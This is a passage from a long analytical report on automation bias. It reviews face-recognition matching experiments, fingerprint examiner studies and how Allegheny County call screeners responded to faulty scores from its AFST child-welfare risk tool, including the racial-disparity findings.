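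The first group was told to ignore the labels. They judged 81% of the same-person pairs correctly when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, the figures were 69% and 61%. The second group was told to check each pair carefully and knew that most labels were right, a task closer to an official reviewer's. When the label was wrong, their accuracy fell from 85% to 66% on same-person pairs and from 70% to 48% on pairs of different people.

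In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build up trust in the labels by telling participants after each answer in the first block whether they had been right, and by leaving out wrong labels until the last block. When the wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 25 points lower than with correct labels for same-person pairs and 39 points lower for pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is imprecise because it is based on only 30 answers, as each participant saw just one pair of different people with a wrong label in that block.

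Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) ran a larger test, reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analyzed the responses of the 343 who could recognize some celebrities' faces. Everyone judged the same 12 difficult pairs. One group saw the faces alone, a second also saw answers that supposedly came from a computer, and a third saw answers that supposedly came from a person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who were shown answers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the answers contained no information about whether the faces matched.

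When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers judged them to be the same person 25% of the time if told they matched, 17% if told they didn't, and 19% if told nothing. This comparison comes closest to isolating how a false match affects a reviewer. The table compares these results with those of Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, using their "unresolved" pairs as the case in which the computer gave no answer.

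| Experiment | What participants had to do | Wrongly accepted with no answer | Wrongly accepted when told "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, first | Ignore the labels | 37% | 39% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second | Check the pairs, knowing most labels were right | 31% | 52% |
| Howard and colleagues | Give their own judgment | 19% | 25% |

The computer's answer raised the rate of these mistakes by 2 to 21 percentage points. But in every row, people would have made more than half of them without it. A reviewer's approval of a false match therefore does not prove automation bias.

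### Seeing less or demanding less

Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might draw attention away from the faces. If so, people who saw labels should be worse at telling whether two faces belong to the same person. Howard and colleagues tested this by using signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones and how readily they answer "same".

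Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people accept and F the share of different-person pairs that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is high when people answer "same" for many pairs of faces that match and few that don't. The criterion measures caution, and it rises when people answer "same" less often, whether or not the faces match.

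| What volunteers were told | H | F | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| Different people | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The groups differed by more than the margin of error in criterion but not in sensitivity. Volunteers who saw "same" apparently perceived the faces as well as the others did but needed less resemblance to accept a match. This fits poorly with the idea that automation bias makes people stop looking. It also suggests that telling reviewers to look harder may not help much, because the problem is how much resemblance they accept as enough.

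A computer's answer influenced people about as much as a person's. Being told "same" instead of "different" raised false acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when the answer came from a computer and by 8.3 when it came from a person. Yet only 8% of those asked distrusted computers to identify people, while 18% distrusted other humans. Participants in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* were similarly swayed by the verdict of a fictional super-recognizer, a person with an exceptional ability to recognize faces. Those who were good at recognizing faces were swayed as much as the others.

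These findings suggest that a confident colleague who says "that's him" may influence an officer about as much as a computer's percentage does, though lawyers for the people wrongfully arrested emphasize the percentage's false authority.

### When people ignore a computer that is right

The opposite mistake was more common when the software was very accurate. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured each participant's accuracy with and without help. In their first experiment, everyone judged 84 pairs of faces alone. Then 53 people judged another 84 with a simulated system's answers, while a control group of 46 continued alone. The system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this.

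With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while the control group stayed at about 75%. Participants who copied all of the system's answers would have reached 97.6%. The aided participants made about 14 mistakes each in the second half, but the system made only two, so at least 12 of the 14 came from overruling it when it was right. Participants in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment also rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones.

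The same people also followed the system's mistakes. When it wrongly labelled two strangers as the same person, their accuracy on those pairs dropped by 14.8 points from the unaided level, compared with 2.6 points in the control group. The system made that mistake on only two pairs across both sets, so this is again a small sample of faces.

In a later experiment in the series, Carragher and Hancock set one simulated system to fail only on pairs that people find easy, with unaided accuracy above 89%. Participants still often failed to correct it. Under the stricter definition of automation bias, which requires that evidence against the machine was available, these mistakes are a clearer case than accepting a near-perfect lookalike, because most people can judge the easy pairs correctly without help.

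Average accuracy can hide which errors a reviewer makes. This matters to police because overruling a correct match loses a lead, while accepting a false one can put an innocent person in jail. A reviewer who made both errors equally often would look unbiased in the totals. The experiments also used systems that were usually right about pairs of faces, whereas candidates from a search of millions may be wrong more often than right. Following the computer more closely would have helped Carragher and Hancock's participants, but it could lead a detective with a weak candidate to arrest the wrong person.

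Reliance may also change with working conditions. Hua, Hancock and Carragher found that *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, volunteers trusted automation more after working with a simulated system. Professionals who use a real one every day may therefore trust it more than volunteers do in a single session.

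### Does a percentage have the same effect?

Police systems often give a number rather than a verdict such as "same". Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of numbers in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 156 American adults online and excluded seven who had guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 149. Participants saw a real surveillance image of a crime suspect with three candidates from a supposed face search. The candidates were lookalikes, all presumably innocent, whom the researchers had found on the internet. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

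The scores changed how similar people thought each face was to the suspect. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the candidate with a score of 98 at 4.21, the one with 90 at 3.58 and the one with 84 at 3.20. But the scores did not change whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% picked the candidate with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

This result counts against the claim that a higher score leads to a false identification. One possible reason is that all three scores were high, so a candidate at 84 may have seemed nearly as well supported as one at 98. The experiment had no candidates with low scores, such as 40, and no group without scores, so it can't show whether scores made people more willing to pick somebody. Overall, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, although most of the candidates did not look much like the suspect. Many participants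 were also inattentive, and 86% made at least two mistakes on a check of six simple statements about what they had seen.

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes, 26.2% the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 22.6% the one who had served in the Coast Guard. A criminal record changed people's choices, while a score did not. The comparison is loose because the two tasks used different faces. It is still relevant to Willie Allen Lynch's case in Jacksonville, where an analyst passed along a candidate's criminal history despite the algorithm's low confidence.

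Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, used a display closer to the one a police operator sees. The team included members of Italy's forensic police, whose system searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. In the study, 180 untrained people looked at a face for five seconds and then searched for it in lists of 50. They could compare any candidate with the original side by side. Half of the lists did not contain the right face. One-third of the participants saw no percentages, one-third saw them with an explanation, and one-third saw them with an instruction to ignore them.

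The percentages made no statistically significant difference to how often people found the right face or picked a wrong one. But the experiment split participants by type of percentage and screen layout into nine groups of only 20, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the right face wasn't in the list, participants who viewed one face at a time wrongly picked someone 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with percentages and 52% with percentages they were told to ignore. For those who saw several faces together, the figures were 31%, 30% and 22%. The difference between the layouts was not quite statistically significant and may be chance, but the results don't show that percentages are harmless.

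People who viewed one face at a time made about 47 side-by-side comparisons each when told to ignore the percentages, compared with 27 when they saw no percentages. The extra comparisons did not improve their answers, and across the whole experiment, people who made more comparisons did slightly worse. People who find a task harder may check more, so the checking may not have caused the mistakes.

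Some evidence also suggests that a score can mislead people less than a decision alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants were equally accurate whether they saw a system's similarity score or its same-or-different decision. But those who saw only the decision leaned toward accepting a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs. When Carragher and Hancock added a similarity rating to the system's answer, accuracy rose by 10.4 points, compared with 8.0 points in the experiment without the rating. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the difference may mean little. A reviewer who sees a score near the threshold can tell that the decision was a close call.

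Computer verdicts clearly influence people's decisions, but the evidence that percentages do is mixed. None of these experiments tested the exact situation of the Jacksonville Beach officer, who had a single candidate with a high score. The obvious test would be to show different people the same pair of faces with a score of 93, a score of 60 or no score.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

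Fingerprint examiners have used computer-ranked candidates for longer than face reviewers have. Their software compares a crime-scene print with a database and lists the most similar prints, closest first. In a 2012 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Dror and colleagues ran such searches but shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

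This is strong evidence that trained professionals can defer to a machine's ranking, because the order was random and could not have reflected real similarity. The examiners did not need to see a score, since position alone showed how the computer had supposedly ranked each candidate. Removing the percentages from a face search might therefore achieve little if the list still runs from most to least similar.

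Other information can influence examiners too. Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged before and falsely told them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. This undermines the idea that an expert's comparison is independent of the rest of the case, though it was not automation bias, because no machine was involved. A detective who compares two faces after hearing that the candidate has a record, or that a witness has picked him, is in a similar position.

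### From volunteers to detectives

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and most of the photographs were clear. Police work differs in ways that could make the mistakes more or less common.

Poor picture quality probably makes these mistakes more common. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, used a grainy photograph of a hooded and partly hidden face. Reviewers who accept a fifth of the closest false matches in passport-style photographs would presumably do worse with that picture. It is less certain that poor pictures also make people defer more. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on an algorithm's answer when masks covered part of the faces. But in the experiment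 with the fictional super-recognizer, the expert's influence did not differ significantly between strong and weak video evidence. Studies of fingerprints, bite marks and polygraph charts support Barragan and colleagues' finding, because outside information influenced examiners more when the material was difficult or unclear.

Longer candidate lists also lead to more mistakes. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues that found this for both novices and professional reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka's participants saw three candidates, while a police search can return dozens or hundreds.

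Professional skill could reduce the mistakes, depending on who does the review. Specialist examiners are much better than students at matching faces, and some research suggests that they are more cautious about declaring a match. But ordinary passport staff are no better than students, and many police users have less training than either group of staff. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Skill also doesn't remove the bias. When researchers gave an AI system's advice to face-matching professionals and novices, both groups did worse where the advice was wrong.

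Human review may also be weakest for the people who most need it, because a reviewer who has trouble with the same faces as the software is less likely to catch its mistakes. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (Dooley, Downing and colleagues, 2021) found that 545 ordinary people were less accurate with women and with darker-skinned faces, and more accurate with faces like their own. The academic algorithms in the study had more trouble with the same groups, but the commercial ones were so accurate that the researchers could not find major differences.

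Detectives also have advantages over volunteers. They can spend days on a comparison, look for a better picture or ask a colleague who doesn't know the result. They also have more reason to be careful, because a mistake could send someone to jail. None of the percentages above should be taken as the rate at which police accept false matches. It is safer to conclude that people often can't distinguish close lookalikes, that being told a computer found a match makes them somewhat more willing to accept it, and that both problems affect careful people too.

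The largest difference is that the volunteers had only faces, and sometimes a few personal details, to go on, while the officers who dealt with Robert Dillon and Jason Killinger also had evidence against the match. The experiments help explain why those officers found the pictures convincing, but not why the other evidence didn't change their minds.

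## Did Allegheny's call screeners follow wrong scores?

Unlike the volunteers in the face experiments, Allegheny's call screeners could check the AFST's score against a family's whole file. For about two and a half years, the tool often showed them a wrong score, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people in a real workplace follow a machine's mistakes.

### What the fault did

When a screener ran the AFST, the software fetched counts of events such as earlier hotline reports and jail bookings from the county's database, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore score a mother with three earlier reports as if she had none. The database records were still correct, and screeners could open them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted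 until February 2019.

After the county found the problem, each report had two scores. The displayed score is what the screener saw, and the correct score is what the model would have produced from the right data. The second score is "correct" only in that sense, and it can still be inaccurate for a given family.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, gives counts showing that most scores displayed from August 2016 to December 2017 were wrong, though usually by only a little. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, write in a note that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. The table also covers the "mandatory screen-in" flag, which was Version 1's default for removal scores of 18 or more.

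| Flag | Score too low | Score correct | Score too high | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared, correctly | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Missing by mistake | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Appeared by mistake | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| Absent, correctly | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Total | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

More than half of the scores were too low and about a quarter were too high. A flag could be missing even when the displayed score was right, because Version 1 displayed the higher of two forecasts but based the flag only on the removal forecast.

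The fault removed 69% of the flags that should have appeared but added only 41 incorrect ones. The data are therefore much better for studying wrongly closed reports (omission errors) than needless investigations (commission errors).

### How the researchers tested the screeners

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, compared decisions from the 19 months before the launch with those from the 17 months after it. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports about families already under investigation, and reports without a score. That left 11,802 reports in which a screener had a real choice.

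The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed anything, since staff who ignored it could hardly show automation bias. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it had a fixed number of investigators, but it chose different families after the launch. Among reports whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while it fell for reports with low and moderate scores. The later version of the paper uses somewhat different data and gives higher rates, but it shows a similar rise, from 65% to 77%. It also shows no such shift between 2015 and early 2016, which makes it less likely that the change was already under way before the launch.

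Next they grouped reports by displayed score and checked whether errors in the score affected screeners' decisions. If screeners had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated reports showing a 13 at the same rate whether the correct score was 9, 13 or 19.

Call screeners did not always follow wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. When a score was too high, they investigated about as often as when the same score was correct, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated somewhat less often.

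The researchers also checked what investigators found, because investigators never see the score. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed score didn't reflect.

### A family whose score was too low

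Suppose a neighbor reports that a 4-year-old is often outside alone at night. The mother has been the subject of three earlier reports and was in jail five months ago. With the right data, the child's removal score would be 19 and the screener would see a mandatory flag. Because of the fault, the queries return zero for both the reports and the jail booking, so the screener sees a 13 and no flag.

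A screener who relied on the screen would take this for an ordinary case, unless they opened the mother's records and saw the history that the calculation had missed. This family is invented, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' data include families like it. Staff investigated about 71% of the reports that should have had a flag, and the rate was roughly the same whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

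Out of 100 such families, the county would investigate about 71 and close the reports on the other 29. Staff would probably have closed most of those 29 reports even without the fault, because they closed about as many when the high score appeared correctly, so the 29 should not all be counted as omission errors.

### Could the wrong scores still have had some influence?

These results rule out blind obedience, but screeners could have used their own information and still have given the score too much weight. A simple model shows how. Let D be the displayed score, R the risk as the screener reads it in the records, on the same scale, and w the weight the screener gives to the display. The screener's overall judgment is then

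J = w × D + (1 − w) × R

Two families might both have a displayed score of 13, while their records suggest 13 for the first and 19 for the second. If w is 0.5, the screener judges the first family at 13 and the second at 16, so the second is more likely to be investigated, as in the data. But if the screen had correctly displayed 19, the screener would have judged the second family at 19, so the wrong score lowered that judgment by three points even though the screener seemed to be resisting it.

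A better test compares families with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Fogliato and colleagues did this with a regression that also controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Families whose displayed score was too low had odds of being investigated about 1.7 times as high as families with the same correct score displayed properly. If wrong scores had strongly influenced staff, they should have investigated the families with low displayed scores less often.

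It is hard to believe that this happened because falsely reassuring scores made screeners more worried. More likely, the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the fault mostly affected families with long records. Those families may have been in more danger than even the correct score indicated. Once staff investigated them, their odds of getting services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. Fogliato and colleagues accept that the fault was not random, and could not reproduce it to find out exactly whom it affected.

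This makes a moderate influence hard to rule out. Even if a score that was too low made screeners less worried about a dangerous family, they could still have investigated that family more often than a safer one. The same problem affects the evidence on missing flags. In the regression, a missing flag by itself was associated with about 20% lower odds of investigation. Because 86% of the reports with a missing flag also had a score that was too low, Fogliato and colleagues offset this decrease against the increase for such scores and concluded that staff had avoided omission errors. But if that increase arose because the fault affected riskier families, it does not show that the missing flags were harmless.

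The comparison may also be skewed because some scores changed when the records did, for instance after staff named a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation can produce new information about a household, which could raise the recalculated score and make the original one look too low. This could explain some of the link between low scores and investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to affect scores less than the faulty queries did, but they didn't analyze the two separately in either version of the study.

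Screeners' decisions tracked the displayed score more closely after the repair. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that, before February 2019, each extra point on the displayed score went with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, among otherwise similar reports. In the rest of 2019, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. We would expect this if screeners had been responding partly to the real history behind the score, which the display now reflected properly. But the county had also introduced a new version of the model and new defaults by then, so the repair may not explain the whole increase.

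### Why a flag differs from a number

The two versions of the study seem to conflict on how staff responded to flags that appeared by mistake. In the 2020 version, staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of the wrongly flagged ones, which the paper presents as a sign that they could recognize a bad recommendation. The later version reports a slight tendency toward automation bias in the same situation.

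Both can be right, because they use different comparisons. The first compares wrong flags with flags in general. The second compares wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports, and finds that the wrongly flagged ones had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated. Investigators were also less likely to find that these families needed services. Wrong flags thus seem to have influenced screeners less than right ones did, but they still seem to have made an investigation more likely.

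The evidence for this bias is thin. It rests on the 41 reports in the table, so if staff had decided four of them differently, the investigation rate would have changed by about ten percentage points. The increase in investigations also fell short of the strict standard of statistical significance that Fogliato and colleagues had set. Nor does the result prove that staff are unaffected by false alarms, since the fault produced so few of them.

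There is still good reason to expect screeners to defer more to a flag than to a number, because a screener who disagrees with a flag has to persuade a supervisor, while one who disagrees with a displayed 13 can simply make a different recommendation. Some screeners may have believed a flag was wrong but decided it wasn't worth arguing, especially when an investigation seemed the safer mistake. In that case the family would get an unnecessary visit even though nobody had trusted the tool too much.

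Cheng and Chouldechova found that once a report had a flag, its exact score was no longer clearly related to the decision. That could mean that staff were reacting to the flag instead of the number, although scores of 18 to 20 leave little room for variation.

### What screeners could check

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was one of the main reasons screeners coped so well. The faulty queries affected the AFST's calculation but not the system staff used to look up a family's history, so a careful screener could notice when the two didn't match. If the fault had been in the records, the screener and the tool would have made the same mistake.

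Screeners also learned things from the caller that were never in the database. The caller might have described an injury, or sounded more interested in a custody dispute than in the child. Screeners normally reviewed the family before running the tool, so they could form their own view before seeing the score, unlike a detective who receives a name from a face search.

Many screeners had also done the job before the score existed and were used to reading the records without it. The AFST didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have made errors either easier or harder to catch. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen "earlier reports: 0" next to a file that showed three. But a neat summary might have persuaded staff they didn't need to open the file.

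The study cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because they were all present throughout. Access to the records was probably essential, since screeners had no other obvious way to notice a missing jail booking. The importance of experience is easier to test, because some screeners had much more than others.

### Experienced and newer screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova divided the hotline's 76 screeners into three groups. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Everyone else counted as temporary. The study covers 28,736 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019, but only about half of these, up to July 2018, had both a displayed score and a correct one.

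The last three rows of the table show changes in the chance of an investigation, in percentage points, adjusted for the details of the report. The last two rows exclude flagged reports.

| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Share of reports handled | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Change for each extra point of displayed score | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Change when the score was too low | +13.8 | +14.8 | +14.0 |
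| Change when the score was too high | −2.0 | +1.7 | −1.5 |

Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. Going from a score of 1 to 20 raised the chance of an investigation by about 21 percentage points for a junior screener and 15 for a senior one. Senior screeners also investigated more reports at every score, by about 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and 4 at the top. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain part of this gap.

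Yet junior screeners were no worse at correcting scores that were too low. All three groups investigated such reports about 14 percentage points more often than reports with the same score displayed correctly. This partly answers a worry De-Arteaga and colleagues had raised, that people who had never worked without the tool might not notice its mistakes. This may not last, because these junior screeners worked alongside colleagues who remembered the old system. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high staff turnover to preserve that knowledge through training.

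None of the groups clearly corrected scores that were too high. Across all staff, with flagged reports included, underestimates raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points and overestimates lowered it by about 4. Screeners may be more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of sending an investigator to a family that doesn't need one. Overestimates may also be harder to spot. A screener can find a jail booking in the file that the score missed, but finding nothing alarming doesn't rule out a problem.

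People do not always correct mistakes in this direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts by Bushway and colleagues (2012), in which people had made arithmetic errors when calculating the recommended sentences. For violent offenses, judges gave shorter sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. These were human rather than machine errors, but the result suggests that the mistakes a decision-maker catches may depend on which outcome seems worse.

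### Whether overrides help

Departing from a score helps only if it improves the decision. There is fairly good evidence that it did when staff investigated a family despite a low score, because investigators then visited and often found that the family needed help. Fogliato and colleagues also found that after the launch, the share of investigations leading to new services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share connected to an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%.

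The opposite kind of override, in which staff close a report despite a high score, is much harder to judge because nobody visits the family to learn what an investigation would have found. Staff closed about a third of flagged reports. Those decisions may have spared some families a pointless investigation and left some children in danger.

Rittenhouse and colleagues partly get around this by counting reports that staff closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of all reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The improvement was among high-risk reports, which suggests the tool caught some cases that screeners used to miss. But more high-risk families went through an investigation that did not lead to a removal. Whether that is a drawback depends on what else the investigation did for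 them, since some may have received help that made a removal unnecessary.

These figures compare decisions before and after the launch, so they don't isolate the overrides. A direct test would follow families with the same high score and compare those staff investigated with those whose reports they closed. Even then, the two groups would differ in whatever led screeners to investigate one family and not another.

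Cheng and Chouldechova give several reasons a screener might disagree with a score without being wrong. The AFST forecasts removal over the following two years, while a screener may be thinking about whether the child is safe tonight. Experienced staff may also notice signs the model does not use, or understand a family's history differently because they know its circumstances.

### Do screeners reduce racial disparities or does the tool?

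Some researchers credit the screeners with making decisions fairer, and others credit the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova, compared the decisions screeners made with the tool to those the tool would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions screeners made with the tool to those they made before they had it, and found that the tool reduced disparities.

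The two findings are compatible because people working with a tool can do better than either would alone. Fogliato and colleagues made both comparisons on the same data. To estimate how the tool would do alone, they assumed that the county investigated the same number of reports but chose those with the highest displayed scores. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | Other children investigated | Gap, Fogliato and colleagues | Gap, Rittenhouse and colleagues |
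|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 | 10.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 | about 7.6 |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 | not estimated |

Using the tool alone would have produced the largest gap. It would also have led to investigations of 65% of reports from areas where at least a fifth of households were below the poverty level, compared with 54% of reports from other areas. When screeners made the decisions, the figures were 58% and 57%.

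Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. That objection is fair if the comparison is used to criticize the county, but the comparison is still the right way to judge what the screeners contributed. It may understate their contribution. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault tended to make the displayed scores too low for Black children and too high for white children, so a tool with correct scores would probably have produced a gap wider than 15 points.

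The two teams disagree about whether the tool changed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of nine points both before and after, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it fell by 3.3 points. One reason may be that the studies cover different periods. Fogliato and colleagues start in January 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues use 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019, which gives them a longer baseline with a wider gap. The groups also differ, as Rittenhouse and colleagues compare only Black and white children. Fogliato and colleagues had less data, and their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. In the 2020 version of their paper, they noted a small fall in investigations for Black children and a small rise for white children.

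In the larger study, Rittenhouse and colleagues assumed that nothing else would have changed the racial gap when the tool launched. They adjusted for the children's ages, the allegation and the kind of person who reported it. After they also adjusted for the risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch, and the tool cut it by 3.1 points. Among high-risk reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

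The test for removals was stronger because abuse reports, which the county always investigates, could serve as a control group. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate is only weakly significant, so the drop could be due to chance.

Rittenhouse and colleagues give much of the credit for narrowing the gap to the default that tells staff to investigate the highest scores. The fault makes this explanation harder to accept, because it lasted for about 30 of the 38 months they studied after the launch, and during the first 17 of those months more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing. They say the fault does not affect their main analysis, because they sorted reports by a score recalculated later. That corrects how they classified the reports, but it doesn't change what the screeners saw. The default may have had less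 effect than they think, or a working tool might have reduced the gap further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the launch could also have made staff pay more attention to family histories in general, which would have affected reports with a missing flag too.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who helped build the AFST, still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data consulting company. Chouldechova, who took part in all three papers on the fault, had earlier published a study of the AFST with Vaithianathan. A replication by people without such ties would be welcome, though neither connection makes the results wrong.

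A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since the county could narrow it by ignoring children who need help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. That gap fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. This evidence is more persuasive than the raw gap, but it uses removals to measure danger, and racial bias could affect those too.

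Cheng and Chouldechova found that, before the fault was repaired, staff investigated Black children's reports 3.5 percentage points more often than white children's reports with the same displayed score. Most of that difference disappeared in comparisons that accounted for whether the score was too low or too high. The difference arose largely because screeners were correcting scores that had understated the risk to Black children. Cheng and Chouldechova caution that this does not rule out bias in the wider system, because historical bias may have shaped the records themselves.

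Overrides do not always narrow racial gaps. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Albright (2019) on bail in Kentucky. Among defendants with low or moderate risk scores, judges there overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap grew. Allegheny's screeners showed no clear difference in how they responded to scores for Black children and other children.

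### The randomized trial of a similar tool

Allegheny did not randomize which screeners saw which scores, but Grimon and Mills randomized access to a score in their Colorado trial. The trial's main result, a fall in hospital visits for injuries, is also valuable because it does not depend on a decision by the child welfare agency.

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the pattern of results suggests that the score let workers concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. If so, the tool helped because workers did not rely on it for everything, which fits what De-Arteaga and colleagues found in Pittsburgh. Grimon and Mills also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in contact with the agency, particularly among low-risk children, whereas in Allegheny the improvement was mainly among high-risk children, the group the default covers. But only 4% of the children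 involved with the Colorado agency were Black, so the finding on disparities may not apply to a county where half of the reports involve a Black child.

The trial compared workers who could see a score with workers who could not. It did not give any of them wrong scores on purpose, so it can't measure how much a wrong score would have misled them. Giving screeners wrong scores on new reports would put children at risk, but a county could test them on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, showing some screeners the correct score, some a wrong one and some none.

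## Do the worst errors come from the reader or from the design of the score?

Even with the right data, the AFST's score can be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. So a screener who reads it exactly as the designers intended can harm a family without any automation bias.

Staff may also defer to scores less than critics fear. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and left out context.

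Even a badly designed score does little harm if staff ignore it. Design matters more when a score sets a default, as in the AFST's high-risk protocol, or determines which names a person sees, as in a facial recognition search.

### A forecast of the agency's own decision

The AFST predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Courts order removals at the county's request, so the prediction reflects how the agency treats families as well as how parents treat their children.

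In an invented example, 10% of the children in each of two groups of families are in serious danger, and the courts remove 80% of those children. The courts also remove 2% of the other children in the first group and 8% in the second. The removal rate is then 9.8% in the first group and 15.2% in the second. A model that forecast removal perfectly would rate the second group as about 55% riskier, although its children are in no more danger. A screener who fully understood the score could still investigate too many families in the second group.

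The tool's forecasts can also affect the data used to build its next version. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and the county can hardly remove a child without investigating the family. Those removals may then enter the data. In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with an office that represents parents, says the tool is "processing its own process". Allegheny's investigators don't see the score, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

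The county's best answer is the hospital data, which suggest that the score contains some information about danger. But the evidence was weaker for Version 2, and a correlation with injuries does not show that the score is equally informative for every group of families.

Readers can make the problem worse, because they could easily mistake "high risk" for a finding that the parents are dangerous. Even among children with a score of 20, fewer than half are later removed from their homes.

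The damage also depends on what the agency does with the score. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on finding potential harms before developers build a system, compares the AFST with Hello Baby, another predictive model in Allegheny County that is part of a program offering families early support. If the score is too high, Hello Baby may lead to an offer of help the family doesn't need, while the AFST may lead to an investigation.

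### What the ACLU's audit tested

The most detailed criticism of the design is *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights work. The county gave the auditors anonymous records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables for each family. It also gave them the weights for several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021.

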